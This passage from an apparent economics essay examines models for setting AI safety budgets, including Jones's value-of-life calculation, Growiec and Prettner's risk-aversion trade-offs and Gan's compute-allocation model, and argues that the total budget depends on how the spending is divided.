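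The 8.1 percent figure is the mean of the simulated budgets, each of which is the right one for a planner who knows the true values. A real planner has to choose one budget before learning which run describes the world, and the best choice may not equal that mean.

A larger problem is that the baseline fails the break-even test. Spending a year's GDP costs each person $86,000 and lowers their risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar, which reduces risk the most, buys a reduction worth only about 40 cents. The model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but weighs the benefit against only one year's cost, which appears to explain its much higher answer.

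If the planner counts all ten years of cost, the best budget in the baseline is zero. Spending anything is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.5 percent. At 5 percent, the median in an expert survey that Jones cites, the best budget is roughly 8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. An enormous budget can therefore still be justified after this correction, but only if the risk is closer to 5 percent than to 1 percent. This weakens Jones's claim, which Gilson quotes, that even a 1 percent probability justifies economically large action.

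### How much depends on risk aversion

Jones had earlier asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year. The answer was 33 percent with logarithmic utility, but 2 percent or less with a relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, because people who are already comfortable then gain little from further consumption and must survive to enjoy it. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent.

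Growiec and Prettner study a similar gamble. Their subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it taking over, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With it, consumption might grow by 30 percent a year, or everyone might die immediately. A planner who discounts the future at 3 percent a year chooses between them, using the utility function

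u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive and θ is relative risk aversion. When θ is 1 this becomes the logarithm of C, which has no upper limit. When θ is 2 it becomes 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1. Somebody living at 100 times the minimum already has a utility of 0.99. Unlimited wealth would add 0.01, so they should refuse it if the risk of death is above 1 percent.

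The answer depends heavily on the minimum consumption people are assumed to need to stay alive. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which is close to assuming that a person can live on one dollar a year. The last column of the table repeats the calculation assuming that people consume 100 times the minimum.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest risk accepted, Growiec and Prettner | Highest risk accepted if people consume 100 times the minimum |
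|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.54% |

Changing risk aversion from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 40,000 in the original figures and about 120 with the lower ratio. Growiec and Prettner are right that risk aversion is decisive. They prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals find such values. But the near-zero tolerances depend as much on what counts as bare survival, and a government shouldn't adopt 0.001 percent as a safety standard on this basis.

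When the danger comes later, a planner's willingness to accept it depends partly on the discount rate. Under the same growth and discounting, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the AI took over. A planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept it only after at least 196 years. Someone who doesn't discount the future would refuse in both cases.

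A planner who accepts a gamble may still pay a lot to make it safer. On Growiec and Prettner's figures, the planner with logarithmic utility would take a 45 percent risk to get 30 percent growth, but would also give up about 19 percent of consumption permanently to remove a 1 percent risk. The high willingness to pay is therefore more robust than the low tolerance for risk. Growiec and Prettner infer that the world spends too little on AI safety, but that follows only if safety can be bought for less than the planner would pay.

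### What a value-of-life budget assumes

Jones's ranges for effectiveness are assumptions, since no one has measured how far spending a year's GDP would lower the chance of extinction. They affect the best budget as much as the risk does. In Jones's formula, the best budget falls to zero if any one of the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness is five times smaller than in the baseline. The third of runs where the best budget is zero therefore includes some where AI is nearly harmless and others where it is dangerous but spending can't help.

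A regulator can avoid putting a price on life by fixing how much people are willing to sacrifice and finding the safest way to use it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed, then minimises the danger within those limits. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting chance is lower.

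These figures also rest on an assumed return to safety research. The choice of where to take the computing power from is the same from either starting point, which is more useful to a planner who doesn't know p. Taking it from customers comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. People who disagree about the danger could agree to take it from customers and argue only about how much service to give up.

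A second objection to Jones's totals is that there may be cheaper ways to save lives. In the baseline, spending a year of US GDP saves American lives at an average of about $34 million each, and a health or road-safety programme could save many more people for the same money. The comparison improves if the government counts people worldwide. Lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point for 8 billion people saves 20 million lives on average, at about $1.5 million each. That is well below a limit of $10 million per life, though a programme that saved lives for $100,000 each should still get the money first.

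Such programmes eventually run out of lives they can save at low cost, and they don't protect the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Someone who gives those generations much weight can reasonably fund AI safety at a higher cost per life. This moral judgement can change the budget more than any of the economic estimates.

The price of $10 million is also based on people's choices about small risks, so it is less reliable for large ones. At that price, avoiding a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which few could pay. A planner should use the figure to judge small reductions in risk and be wary of multiplying it to set a national budget.

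### Why the total can't settle the division

Break-even analysis is the only approach in this section that treats the probability of a failure (p) and the resulting loss (L) separately. In Jones's model, a disaster kills everyone, and spending changes only its probability. Gordon and Loeb's rule also concerns the probability of a breach, and in Gan's work, safety research makes a catastrophe less likely but no less severe.

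Growiec and Prettner come slightly closer, because they allow extinction to happen later. Postponing extinction would reduce the loss even if it remained certain, so a measure that delayed it by 50 years would count as damage limitation. They also describe an AI that runs the whole economy and then stops working, leaving people to rebuild with their own labour. Manual skills and stored tools would be valuable in that case, but they don't calculate any case that includes a recovery.

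Jones's budget can still include containment and food reserves if they make extinction less likely, as they do in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula. But the model doesn't separate spending on these measures from spending on preventing the first failure, so it can't show which is cheaper. It also leaves out the benefit of reducing damage from failures that people survive.

A planner therefore can't set the total budget before deciding how to divide it, because the division affects how much risk the money removes. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. If spending one year's GDP, divided well, would remove half of that removable risk, the best budget is roughly 8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. If the same amount, divided badly, would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, even the first dollar yields a survival benefit worth only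 65 cents, so the best budget is zero.
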